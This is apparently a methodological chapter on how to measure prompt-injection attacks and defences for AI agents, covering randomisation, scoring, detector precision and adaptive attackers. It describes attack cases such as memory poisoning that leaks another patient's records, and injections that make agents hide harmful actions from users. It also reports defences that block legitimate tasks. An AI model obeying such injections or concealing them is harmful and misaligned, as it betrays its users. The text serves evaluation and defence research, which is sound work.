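### Why the draw covers whole tasks

Making a new draw at every step, as the tests of faulty tools do, works poorly for injections because the steps of a task aren't independent. Once the agent has read an injection, the text stays in its context and can influence everything it does afterwards.

The effect of an injection can take a while to appear. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests attacks on language models that control robots. When the injection came through the robot's observations, the median step at which the robot first left its task was between 5 and 19, depending on the type of attack. When the attacker changed the task description directly, the median was step 0 or 1. A tester who counted every step after the injection as clean would have recorded much of the damage in the clean group.

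Treating steps as separate observations also makes a test look more precise than it is. Fifty tasks with 20 steps each have 1,000 steps in total, but if one early injection changes the next 15 steps, those steps aren't 15 independent observations. Rashidi avoided this problem by altering one tool result in each trial and counting the attack as successful if any later action in the trial contained the attacker's target.

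Drawing at each step also brings back the imbalance that randomisation is supposed to remove. If every step has probability p of carrying an injection, the chance that a task with k steps has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2, the chance of an attack is 36% for a task with 2 steps and 89% for a task with 10. Longer tasks are therefore more likely to be attacked. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* makes the same point about its tool faults.

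Suppose that, in the earlier example, the 100 easier tasks take 2 steps each and the 100 harder ones take 10. On average, the attacked group will contain 36 easier and 89 harder tasks, and the clean group 64 easier and 11 harder ones. If the injections had no effect, the agent would still complete about 66% of the attacked tasks and 77% of the clean ones. The injections would seem to lower the completion rate by 11 percentage points, even though every draw was random.

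Drawing at each step also makes defences harder to compare, because a defence that makes the agent double-check its work adds steps, and each extra step brings another chance of an injection. If the tester instead draws once per task, before the run starts, the agent's actions can't change which group the task is in.

Whole tasks are independent only if nothing carries over from one to the next. A new container resets files and settings, but an agent with long-term memory also needs its memory reset, because earlier memories can change how often an attack succeeds. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used ordinary queries to put a false instruction into the shared memory of an agent that looks up medical records, so that it would return the wrong patient's data. With an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62%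 of the time when the memory had started empty, but 6.67% of the time when it already held six ordinary records, two of them about the same patient.

That experiment used only one pair of patients, and the attacker was another user of the system, so the exact figures may not apply to other attacks. But it shows that if a tester runs tasks one after another without clearing the memory, the result for the fortieth task may depend on the previous 39.

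Sometimes the tester wants this dependence. Weng and colleagues let their defence keep its memory from one case to the next because they wanted to see it learn, but gave each of the nine simulated agents a separate memory. The 80 attacks on each agent therefore form a single learning history, not 80 independent trials. To measure how much the result depends on the order of the attacks, a tester would need to run several shuffled sequences, each from a fresh start.

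### Independent draws and fixed counts

Two common methods turn an injection rate into an assignment. With independent draws, the program decides at random for each task separately, using the rate as the probability of an injection. With a fixed count, it shuffles the task list and gives an injection to the first tasks, up to the required number.

At a rate of 25% over 200 tasks, independent draws give 50 injections on average, but the actual number varies. Its standard deviation is

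√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1

About 95% of draws would give between 38 and 62 injections. A shuffle gives exactly 50 every time.

In a large test, the choice between independent draws and a fixed count is mostly a matter of convenience, as long as the tester divides by the actual number of attacked runs, not the intended 50. In a small test, independent draws can miss the intended rate by a wide margin. With eight tasks and a rate of 25%, there is a 10% chance that no task gets an injection. A fixed count also makes the cost of a test easier to predict and ensures that two tests of the same size have the same number of attacked runs.

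An ordinary shuffle can still spread the injections unevenly. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, including 40 in Workspace and 16 in Banking. A shuffle of the whole list might give Banking one injection or eight. Experimenters in other fields often avoid this with stratified randomisation, which means shuffling within each group. At a rate of about 25%, that would give 10 injections in Workspace, 5 each in Slack and Travel, and 4 in Banking. The tester can spread the attacker goals evenly in the same way.

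### Choosing the injection rate

Most published tests contain far more attacked runs than clean ones:

| Test | Attacked runs | Clean runs | Share of runs with an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *INFUSE*, all models, no defence | 26,220 | 720 | 97% |
| AgentDojo, original full crossing | 629 | 97 | 87% |
| Weng and colleagues, each AgentDojo or AgentDyn agent | 80 | 15 | 84% |
| Weng and colleagues, each agent in their own benchmark | 80 | 20 | 80% |
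| Boisvert and colleagues, banner attack on the Reddit copy | 114 | 114 | 50% |

Real agents encounter injections far less often. In the survey of the public web described earlier, Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages per million. A test that copied this rate would need very many runs to include a single attack.

For most agents, a high injection rate in the test doesn't distort the attack success rate, because the success rate counts only attacked runs and an agent that starts each task afresh has no information about how many other tasks carry an injection. A high injection rate can affect the results of a defence that learns from experience. Weng and colleagues' defence faced an attack in at least 80% of its cases and could receive up to ten explicit reports of successful attacks on each simulated agent. A real user's agent might take years to gather the same experience,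 so the improvement from 35.0% to 6.1% shows what the defence can learn from 80 attacks, but not how soon a user would benefit.

The rate also affects what share of a detector's alarms are genuine. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) points out that in ordinary use, a detector sees harmless content much more often than injections.

If each task can run only once, the main choice is how many tasks to attack. Attacking more tasks gives a more precise attack success rate. But comparing completed work between attacked and unattacked tasks requires enough tasks in both groups, and the comparison is most precise when the groups are about equal in size. The following table shows the typical chance error (one standard deviation) for 200 tasks, assuming that attacks succeed 20% of the time and that the agent completes 70% of tasks in both groups.

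| Injection rate | Attacked tasks | Clean tasks | Error in attack success rate | Error in difference in completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 190 | 12.6 points | 14.9 points |
| 25% | 50 | 150 | 5.7 points | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 4.0 points | 6.5 points |
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 3.2 points | 8.1 points |

A tester would learn little about attacks if only 5% of tasks carried an injection. The choice of rate matters less than one might expect between 25% and 80%, and a tester who cares mainly about attack success can reasonably choose a high rate.

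Even when half the tasks carry an injection, the typical error in the difference is 6.5 points, so a single test of 200 tasks couldn't reliably detect an injection that reduces completed work by 5 points. Running every task both with and without an injection usually does better, because it doubles the number of runs and removes differences in difficulty between the groups. This is probably why such paired designs are more common. Injecting only a random sample of tasks makes more sense when runs are long and expensive, or when the test is meant to resemble a normal working day, in which only some tasks contain an attack.

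### Reusing and changing the seed

A random-number generator produces numbers that look random but depend entirely on its seed. With the same seed, the same program produces the same sequence. A seeded assignment with a fixed count usually works like this:

1. The tester lists the tasks in a fixed order and sets the injection rate.
2. The program starts its random-number generator from the chosen seed and shuffles the list.
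3. It marks the first tasks on the shuffled list, up to the required number, as attacked.
4. For each of these tasks, it draws one of the compatible injections.
5. It saves the assignment before the agent starts any task.

The seed reproduces the assignment only if everything else stays the same. If someone adds a task or sorts the list differently, the same seed will produce a different assignment. Saving the full assignment is therefore safer than recording only the seed.

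Reusing the seed gives every defence the same assignment, so one defence can't have a lower attack success rate because it got easier attacks. Testers don't always keep the assignment the same. *INFUSE* planned to compare defences on ten tasks, but for four of the five models it ran three of the defences on only seven. For some models, the runs without a defence covered a different set of tasks from the runs with one. The largest reduction it reports, from 58.2% to 14.3% with explicit warnings in the prompt, is too big for the different tasks to explain fully, but a gap of a few points would be harder to trust.

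Comparisons between separate studies have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues plotted GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the same chart, with attack success rates of 11.3% and 14.3%. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from the 80 pairs listed earlier, which include no Banking tasks. The Claude figure comes from a published test that used different attack methods and only Banking tasks, so the 3-point gap is almost no evidence of which model is safer.

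If every defence is to face the same assignment of attacks, the seed must not depend on the defence's name. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* derives the seed for each fault from the task, the step and several other details, including the method under test. The paper says the methods share a set of seeds so that they face matching faults. But if the method's name helps determine the seed, two methods could get faults in different places even when they start from the same number.

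A single seed also doesn't show how much the result depends on that particular draw. Suppose attacks would succeed on 20% of AgentDojo's 629 original pairs, and a tester draws 80 of them. The rate among the 80 would typically differ from 20% by about 4 percentage points, just because of which pairs were drawn. Repeating the test with several seeds shows this variation. Weng and colleagues used one fixed sample, which makes their comparison between defences fairer but doesn't show how much another sample would have changed the results.

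With several seeds, a careless or dishonest tester can also choose which results to report. The standard precaution is to fix the seeds before the first run and report the results for all of them.

The assignment seed controls which tasks carry which injections, but not how the agent behaves. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and the company that runs the model may not let testers control this. *INFUSE* sets the models' temperature, which governs this randomness, to zero and records a seed for every run, but warns that models reached over the internet may still give different outputs the next time. Two runs with the same assignment can therefore end differently, so testers have to repeat runs to measure that variation separately.

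Some rules sort tasks into groups without deciding which tasks carry an injection. To run 1,838 attacked tasks from the DTap benchmark, Chen and colleagues sorted them by subject, type and risk, then placed them in turn into 33 groups so that several groups could run at the same time. Every task already had its injection, and moving a task to another group wouldn't have changed what the agent read. Before starting, their program checked that the list of tasks and its order were exactly as expected, which is also a useful precaution for a seeded draw.

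## Scoring the runs: attacks, completed work and false alarms

After the runs, the tester has a record of the agent's actions, the final state of the computer and the agent's final reply to the user. To calculate an attack success rate from these records, the tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Two teams that decide differently can report different rates for the same runs.

### Attempted and completed attacks

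An agent may start on the attacker goal and fail to finish it. Some testers therefore report an attempt rate as well as the attack success rate:

attempt rate = attacked runs in which the agent tries to achieve the attacker goal ÷ all attacked runs

In RedTeamCUA, Liao and colleagues found that GPT-4o had an attempt rate of 92.5% and an attack success rate of 66.2%. For Operator, the figures were 14.1% and 7.6%. The gap was widest for theft. When an injection on the forum asked for a private file, GPT-4o tried to send it in 88.3% of cases but never succeeded. The attack success rate is the better measure of present harm, but the attempt rate is a better guide to what a more capable agent with the same weakness would do.

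Researchers define attack success differently. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) uses "attack success rate" for the share of attacked runs in which the agent attempts the injected action. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a strict rate, which counts only runs in which the agent takes the action the attacker wanted with the right details, and a relaxed rate, which also counts attempts. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents on Android phones, counts partly completed attacks as successes and leaves out runs in which the agent never reached the injection.

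Suppose that in 100 attacked runs, the agent never reaches the injection in 20, achieves the attacker's goal in 24, starts on that goal without finishing in 16 and ignores the injection in 40. The attack success rate is 24% if only completed attacks count and 40% if attempts count too. The *MobileWorldSafety* formula counts attempts but excludes the 20 runs that never reached the injection, so it gives 40 ÷ 80, or 50%.

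Leaving out unexposed runs can greatly raise the attack success rate. In an AgentDojo experiment with four models, *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) found that the agent met the injection in only 1,089 of 2,592 attacked runs. Dividing the number of successful attacks by the exposed runs instead of all attacked runs would make any attack success rate 2.4 times as high.

The attacker's goal can also happen without an attack. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in long documents, including code changes that a model had to approve or reject. GPT-4o approved 27% of the changes both without an injection and with a simple one telling it to approve. The attack therefore had a "success rate" of 27% but apparently no effect. This problem is smaller when the goal is something an agent is unlikely to do by accident, such as paying a stranger. In *What Counts as the Same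 Task?*, the attacker's goal never occurred in 288 clean runs.

### Completed work

Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and testers calculate it separately for clean and attacked runs:

utility in clean runs = clean runs in which the agent completes the user task ÷ all clean runs

utility in attacked runs = attacked runs in which the agent completes the user task ÷ all attacked runs

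Without the utility figures, a defence that makes the agent refuse every task would get the best possible score. The attacker would achieve their goal in none of 100 attacked runs, so the attack success rate would be 0 ÷ 100 = 0%. Only the utility figures, also 0%, show that the agent is useless.

Real defences can come close to this. *CT0* (2026) tested several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks, each with one clean run and two attacked runs. A guard that blocked fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, so it would have ranked first on attack success alone. But with that guard the agent completed the task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, compared with 42 without a guard. Another guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 and completed clean tasks from 23 to 13. With a third, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 22 of those 23 clean tasks.

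Researchers also disagree about how to score a run in which the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues do not count these runs towards utility under attack, because the user got an unwanted side effect. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) scores the two outcomes independently, so such a run counts as both a completed task and a successful attack. The *What Counts as the Same Task?* experiment had 186 of these runs. The stricter definition is closer to what a user wants, but independent scores make it easier to see what happened.

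Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes subtract utility in attacked runs from 100% and call the result the "untargeted attack success rate". This figure is easy to misread because it includes every task the agent would have failed anyway. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks in both clean and attacked runs has an untargeted attack success rate of 30%, even though the attacks had no effect.

### Attacks the user would notice

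An agent that forwards private emails may mention this in its final reply, which gives the user a chance to change a password or warn someone. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, divide successful attacks accordingly:

covert success rate = attacked runs in which the attack succeeds and the final reply does not reveal it ÷ all attacked runs

overt success rate = attacked runs in which the attack succeeds and the final reply reveals it ÷ all attacked runs

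attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

A program can check whether the attack succeeded, but judging whether the agent's reply reveals the attack requires reading it. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, giving it the user task, the attacker goal and the reply. It labelled an attack overt if the reply named something that came from the injection, such as the attacker's email address, or described an action outside the user's request. Searching only for names would miss replies that reveal the attack in different words.

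Other testers make concealment a condition of success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios that did this. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model then scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. The attack counted only if it passed the threshold of 7 on every criterion. Seven scenarios used only the action check, and two used only the reply scores. The researchers based the threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data.

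An attack that the agent carries out and then reports would count as a failure under this rule but as a success in AgentDojo, so the rule should make the competition's rates lower. Dziemian and colleagues also divide successes by the number of tries rather than the number of submissions, which lowers the rates further. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 tries and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

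Both studies measure what the agent discloses in its reply, which can differ from what a user notices. Users may skim a long reply and miss the sentence about a forwarded email, or find the email later in the "sent" folder.

### Final-state checks and model judges

A tester can write a script that inspects the computer at the end of the run to decide whether an attack succeeded. The script might check whether a certain file is gone, regardless of whether the agent deleted it with a command or by dragging it to the bin. Alternatively, the tester can give the record of the run to a language model and ask whether the attack succeeded.

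Liao and colleagues used scripts to measure the attack success rate because a model judging a run would also read the injection, which could mislead it. But a script that checks only the outcome can't distinguish an agent that ignored the injection from one that tried to obey it and failed, so they used GPT-4o as a judge for the attempt rate.

Final-state checks can also miss attacks that went ahead. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used AgentDojo's checks on a fully compromised model with no defence. The measured success rate was 75.0% for attacks that sent money and 90.0% for attacks that sent email, although one would expect every attack to succeed. In some cases the agent had made the attacker's call but had not met another condition for success, such as having already read the data it was supposed to steal. Whether these cases should count depends on whether the tester is measuring harm or loss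 of control.

*Beyond Instruction Override* uses scripts to check the agent's actions and the emails it sent. When the outcome is free text, a script extracts the relevant part, such as the body of an email to one recipient, and Claude Sonnet 4 answers a yes-or-no question about it three times, with the majority deciding. The judge sees only the extracted text, which limits the risk of misleading it, although an attacker's words could still reach it if the agent had copied them into the email. A script that crashes counts as "false", so a bug in an attack check would make the agent look safer than it is.

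Testers who rely on judges can compare a sample of the verdicts with human ones. For VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues labelled 100 records by hand. The judges' majority vote was nearly always right about attempts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone was right in only 91% of those records.

A judge can be reliable on one question and poor on another. For *INFUSE*, three people labelled 219 items without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges found 95% of the cases in which the people said the agent had complied with the injection, even partly or unsuccessfully, and 93% of the cases the judges reported were correct. On a separate measure of compromise, the figures were only 60% and 71%. False reports partly offset missed cases in the overall rate, so the judges would have reported only about 15% fewer compromises than the people did, even though they missed 40% of them. An overall rate that looks about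 right is therefore weak evidence that the verdicts on individual runs are correct.

### Content that a defence discards

A defence can score well on both attack success and utility while damaging the user's work. Suppose a user asks for a translation of some product reviews, and one review contains an instruction to ignore the others and call the product terrible. A model might obey the instruction, translate it or silently leave it out. Translating it and leaving it out both count as resisting the attack, but leaving it out makes the translation incomplete. The omission is easy to miss because the rest of the text still reads well.

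Hermon, Gupta and colleagues built a test called SecFid to measure this loss (*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, ICML 2026). They inserted questions into documents so that a model's output would show whether it obeyed the question, processed it as part of the document, or ignored it. In one example, the user wants a list of the universities in a document, and the inserted question asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California". A model that processes it as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

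The test has 1,168 examples of extracting names, counting, translating and editing. For the translations and edits, software compared the model's output with two reference versions, one containing the inserted question and one without it, and chose the closer match. The two main measures are:

security = 1 − share of outputs that obey the inserted question

fidelity = 1 − share of outputs that ignore it

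None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting scored high on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity. The two most secure models, both Llama models trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe described earlier, each reached 99.3% security, with fidelity of 73.9% and 71.0%.

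These fidelity scores need care, because an output that doesn't ignore the question hasn't necessarily preserved it. A model that answers "California" and nothing else gets full credit for fidelity. The share of outputs that kept the question as data gives a different picture of the two best-known defences on the smaller Llama model:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Security | Fidelity | Kept the question as data |
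|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |

SecAlign lowered fidelity but increased the share of outputs that kept the content, because a hijacked model usually also fails to do the user's task. DefensiveTokens, which adds a few trained tokens to the model's input, made both worse. University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) breaks down the 574 examples in which the undefended model had answered the injected question. With SecAlign, the model processed the content correctly in 54% of these and suppressed the question in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, the figures were 27% and 60%. The two defences would look almost equally good to a tester who measured only attack success.

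Hermon and colleagues also found low fidelity among agents. In 252 scenarios where the question was in the result of a tool call, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 all had 100% security, but their fidelity was 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%. Fidelity was 37.3% and 31.7% for the SecAlign models, and 40.9% and 44.0% for the same Llama models without SecAlign, so the defence can account for only about 4 and 12 points of the loss.

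Further training can reduce this trade-off. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model further, rewarding it most for processing the question, less for ignoring it and least for obeying it. On editing tasks, which they had left out of the training, the share of outputs that ignored the question fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model still obeyed it less than 1% of the time. These results are for fixed attacks, so they don't show whether the retrained model would stay secure against adaptive ones.

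### Detectors on long documents and realistic pages

A detector can fail by missing an injection or by flagging harmless content:

false-negative rate = injected items that the detector misses ÷ all injected items

false-positive rate = clean items that the detector flags ÷ all clean items

Neither rate means much without the other, because a detector can get a false-negative rate of 0% by flagging everything or a false-positive rate of 0% by flagging nothing.

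Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on four kinds of long document, with 100 synthetic examples of each kind. The injections were disguised as messages from someone in authority, such as a conference organiser. Each cell in this table shows the false-positive rate, then the false-negative rate.

| Detector | Academic papers | CVs | Email threads | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
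| Known-answer detection | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| DataSentinel | 100% / 0% | 99% / 0% | 77% / 14% | 54% / 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% / 0% | 41% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 73% / 5% |
| Attention Tracker | 43% / 3% | 35% / 0% | 43% / 21% | 23% / 19% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% / 62% | 0% / 42% | 1% / 98% | 0% / 37% |
| PIShield | 0% / 34% | 0% / 45% | 0% / 85% | 0% / 13% |
| DeBERTa | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
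| Embedding-based detector | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

The two detectors at the top flagged every document and the two at the bottom flagged none, so their output could not distinguish injected documents from clean ones. PIShield was the most useful because it never raised a false alarm, but it missed 85% of the injected email threads. Results were similar on real documents, including rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron.

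Splitting each document into segments and flagging the document if any segment looked suspicious didn't solve the problem. Shorter segments reduced the misses but increased the false alarms, because more segments mean more chances of a mistake. The study tested single documents rather than agents at work, so it is better evidence about long emails and files than about screens full of short labels.

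Ordinary web pages contain many things that look like injections, such as hidden text that helps blind visitors or hidden form fields for security codes. If only the attacked pages in a test have hidden text, a detector can score well just by looking for it. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, therefore added harmless distractors of this kind to both clean and attacked pages. They built 14,719 pages from the anonymised text of real websites and used 3,680 of them for testing.

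Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of injected pages that a detector flags and the share of clean pages that it lets through. Across more than 20 detection models, it averaged 90.2% on pages without distractors and 81.2% on pages with three. Adding more distractors made little further difference. A test that used only pages without distractors would have overstated how well these models work on the web.

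Zhang and colleagues' detector, also called BrowseSafe, caught 84.1% of the injected pages. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%, though their published scores imply about 1.7% on the test pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to give a verdict on 419 to 669 pages, depending on its settings, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm. Counting refusals this way is reasonable if the program withholds any page without a verdict, but it can make the model look better at finding injections than it is.

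### How many alarms are genuine

A user who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the detector's precision, which depends on the injection rate as well as on the detector:

precision = (r × c) ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the injection rate, c is the share of injections that the detector catches and f is its false-positive rate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean tasks. In 100,000 tasks, it would do as follows:

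| Tasks with an injection | Injections caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. As injections become rarer, it has fewer to catch, but the clean tasks still produce about 1,000 false alarms. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

The assumed 95% is generous for attacks on agents. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that two widely used detectors and a language-model judge caught only 7–37% of indirect attacks aimed at agents. Even very good detectors lose precision when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one detector's precision falls from 89.3% when 1 in 10 inputs contains an injection to 7.0% when 1 in 1,000 does.

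Reducing false alarms raises precision much more than catching the last few injections. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example in which a detector catches 90% of attacks and 1 in 1,000 interactions contains an attack. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%. Catching every attack instead would raise it only to about 9%.

Such low false-positive rates are hard to measure. PIShield raised no false alarms on 400 synthetic documents, but that result is consistent with a true rate of almost 1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares detectors at a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, but it sets each detector's threshold on the same clean data it uses to measure that rate. A developer has to choose the threshold in advance and may get a different rate in use.

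The injection rate on the open web may be far below 1 in 1,000. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on fewer than ten pages per million. At that rate, fewer than one in 1,000 of the example detector's alarms would be real. The rate for a given agent could be much higher, because their count was a lower bound and an attacker may target a particular user's inbox.

A detector's false-positive rate per page also differs from its rate per task. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean pages and an agent reads 50 of them during a task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, assuming the errors are independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore also reports the share of tasks with at least one flagged tool result.

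The injection rate does not affect the attack success rate or any other measure calculated from only attacked or only clean runs, provided that the kinds of task stay the same. These measures include the attempt rate, the covert success rate, both utility measures and a detector's false-positive and false-negative rates. Balanced accuracy is also unaffected because it gives attacked and clean runs equal weight. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that the same is true of the area under the ROC curve, a common score for how well a detector ranks injected items above clean ones.

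Measures that pool attacked and clean tasks depend on the share of tasks attacked. If an agent completes 80% of clean tasks and 50% of attacked ones, its overall completion rate is 65% when half the tasks are attacked and 79.7% when 1 in 100 is. Accuracy can be even more misleading. If 1 in 1,000 tasks contains an injection, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time.

The F1 score, which combines precision with the catch rate, has the same weakness. BrowseSafe scored 0.904 on a test in which about half the pages contained an injection. If its error rates stayed the same but only 1 in 1,000 pages contained an injection, its precision would fall from 97.8% to about 5% and its F1 score to about 0.09.

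Low precision doesn't necessarily make a detector useless, since a missed attack may cost far more than a false alarm. Hermon and colleagues derive a simple rule for when to drop a suspicious passage. A system should do so if the probability that the passage is an attack exceeds

cost of losing harmless content ÷ (cost of losing harmless content + cost of a hijack)

At 9% precision, acting on the alarm makes sense if a hijack is more than about ten times as bad as losing harmless content. That is probably true for an agent that can move money, but probably not for one that only translates reviews.

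Zhang and colleagues suggest that a program that recovers smoothly from false alarms could tolerate a false-positive rate of 5% or even 10% to catch more injections. This may suit an agent that reads one or two pages per task. But at a rate of 10% per page, an agent that reads 50 pages per task would almost certainly face at least one false alarm each time.

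## Choosing how strong the attacker is and how many attempts it gets

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as on the agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released in September with its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, gives results for two automated attackers. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, ran both against Claude Opus 5 in the same 40 coding scenarios. One succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts, while the other, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%.

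The tester has to decide where the injections come from and how many tries the attacker gets. The injections can come from a fixed list, attacks that worked on another model, people, or an adaptive attacker.

### Fixed and transferred attacks

A fixed attack set is a list of injections written before the test, such as AgentDojo's standard injection. Fixed sets take little effort to use, and every model faces the same text. A low attack success rate shows that an agent resists those injections and probably others with similar wording, but it is weak evidence that the agent resists injections with new wording. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they do so well that the tests can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

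Testers can get harder attacks by finding injections that work on one model and trying them on another. This imitates an attacker who develops injections on whatever model they have and hopes they will also work on the target. A low attack success rate then shows that the agent resists injections that worked on the first model, so how informative the result is depends on which model that was.

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that succeed against one model also work on others. They reran 2,679 successful attacks from the public competition discussed in the previous section on its 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but they worked 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on every other model.

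A tester who developed attacks only on Qwen would thus have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score, although people in the same competition successfully attacked it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The transfer rates may be somewhat inflated, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. But that can't explain why attacks transferred easily from strong models to weak ones and rarely from weak to strong.

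Some successful attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again. The result of a single try therefore depends partly on chance, which is one reason to report results over several tries.

### The case for adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) argues that testing a defence with fixed attacks that predate it is unrealistic, because in practice an attacker can study the defence after its release and look for a way round it. Nasr and colleagues therefore adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

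Meta-SecAlign, the training method described earlier, followed the same pattern. Low scores against a strong adaptive attacker are therefore the best evidence of security that this kind of test can give, but they apply only to that attacker. No one could have predicted the 90.93% from the 2.68% for Opus 5 alone.

Automated attackers also vary in how closely they adapt to the model under test. Gray Swan trained its attacker on the 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the same scenarios against the new models. The results therefore partly measure how well the attacker transfers to models it wasn't trained against.

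A test can overstate how well a model resists attacks if the developer used the same attacker to improve the model. OpenAI built its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that the company could fix before wider release. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but a model hardened with one attacker's help will probably do worse against an unfamiliar one.

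Anthropic objects that tests with adaptive attackers give the attacker far more advantages than it would have in real life. Gray Swan's attacker practises on the exact scenarios in the test and gets 200 tries at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that each extra attempt raises the chance that someone will notice.

This is a good reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast. Someone who plants an injection in a forum comment may not know which agent will read it or what its user wants, and may never find out whether it worked. But many commercial agents are open to anyone with an account, so an attacker can first practise on their own account without the victim noticing, though the company that runs the agent might.

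An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. Anthropic explains in its account of prompt injection that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works 0.1% of the time, the attacker can expect about one success from that mailing. That rate may reassure each user and still be worth the attacker's time.

Tests with a practised, persistent attacker are most useful for deciding what an agent should be allowed to access, because they show what could happen to a valuable target. Tests that allow one or a few attempts are closer to what an ordinary user will face.

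### The Gray Swan competition

Human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can invent attacks that aren't on any list. Gray Swan's three-week competition, supported by several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 red-teamers. They made roughly 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved computer use. Each began partway through a conversation and had one place for an injection, such as an email or an advertisement. The attacker's goal was always close to the agent's legitimate work. For instance, if the agent was looking for urgent emails, the attacker might try to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it.

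Participants could read the conversation before writing their injection, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. They didn't know which model they were attacking, because the website gave the models random names. Most of the models ran without the extended reasoning that many can do before they answer.

Dziemian and colleagues report results by model for 37 scenarios, leaving out the four in an opening round. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). Participants succeeded against Gemini at least once in each of the 37 scenarios.

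Across all models, attacks succeeded most often in tool-calling scenarios (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). But the models at the two ends of the ranking were most vulnerable in computer use. The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was 1.1% in computer use, compared with 0.6% in tool calling, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 16.2%, compared with 8.9%.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The correlation between science scores and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. The researchers think the way a company trains its models matters more than their capability.

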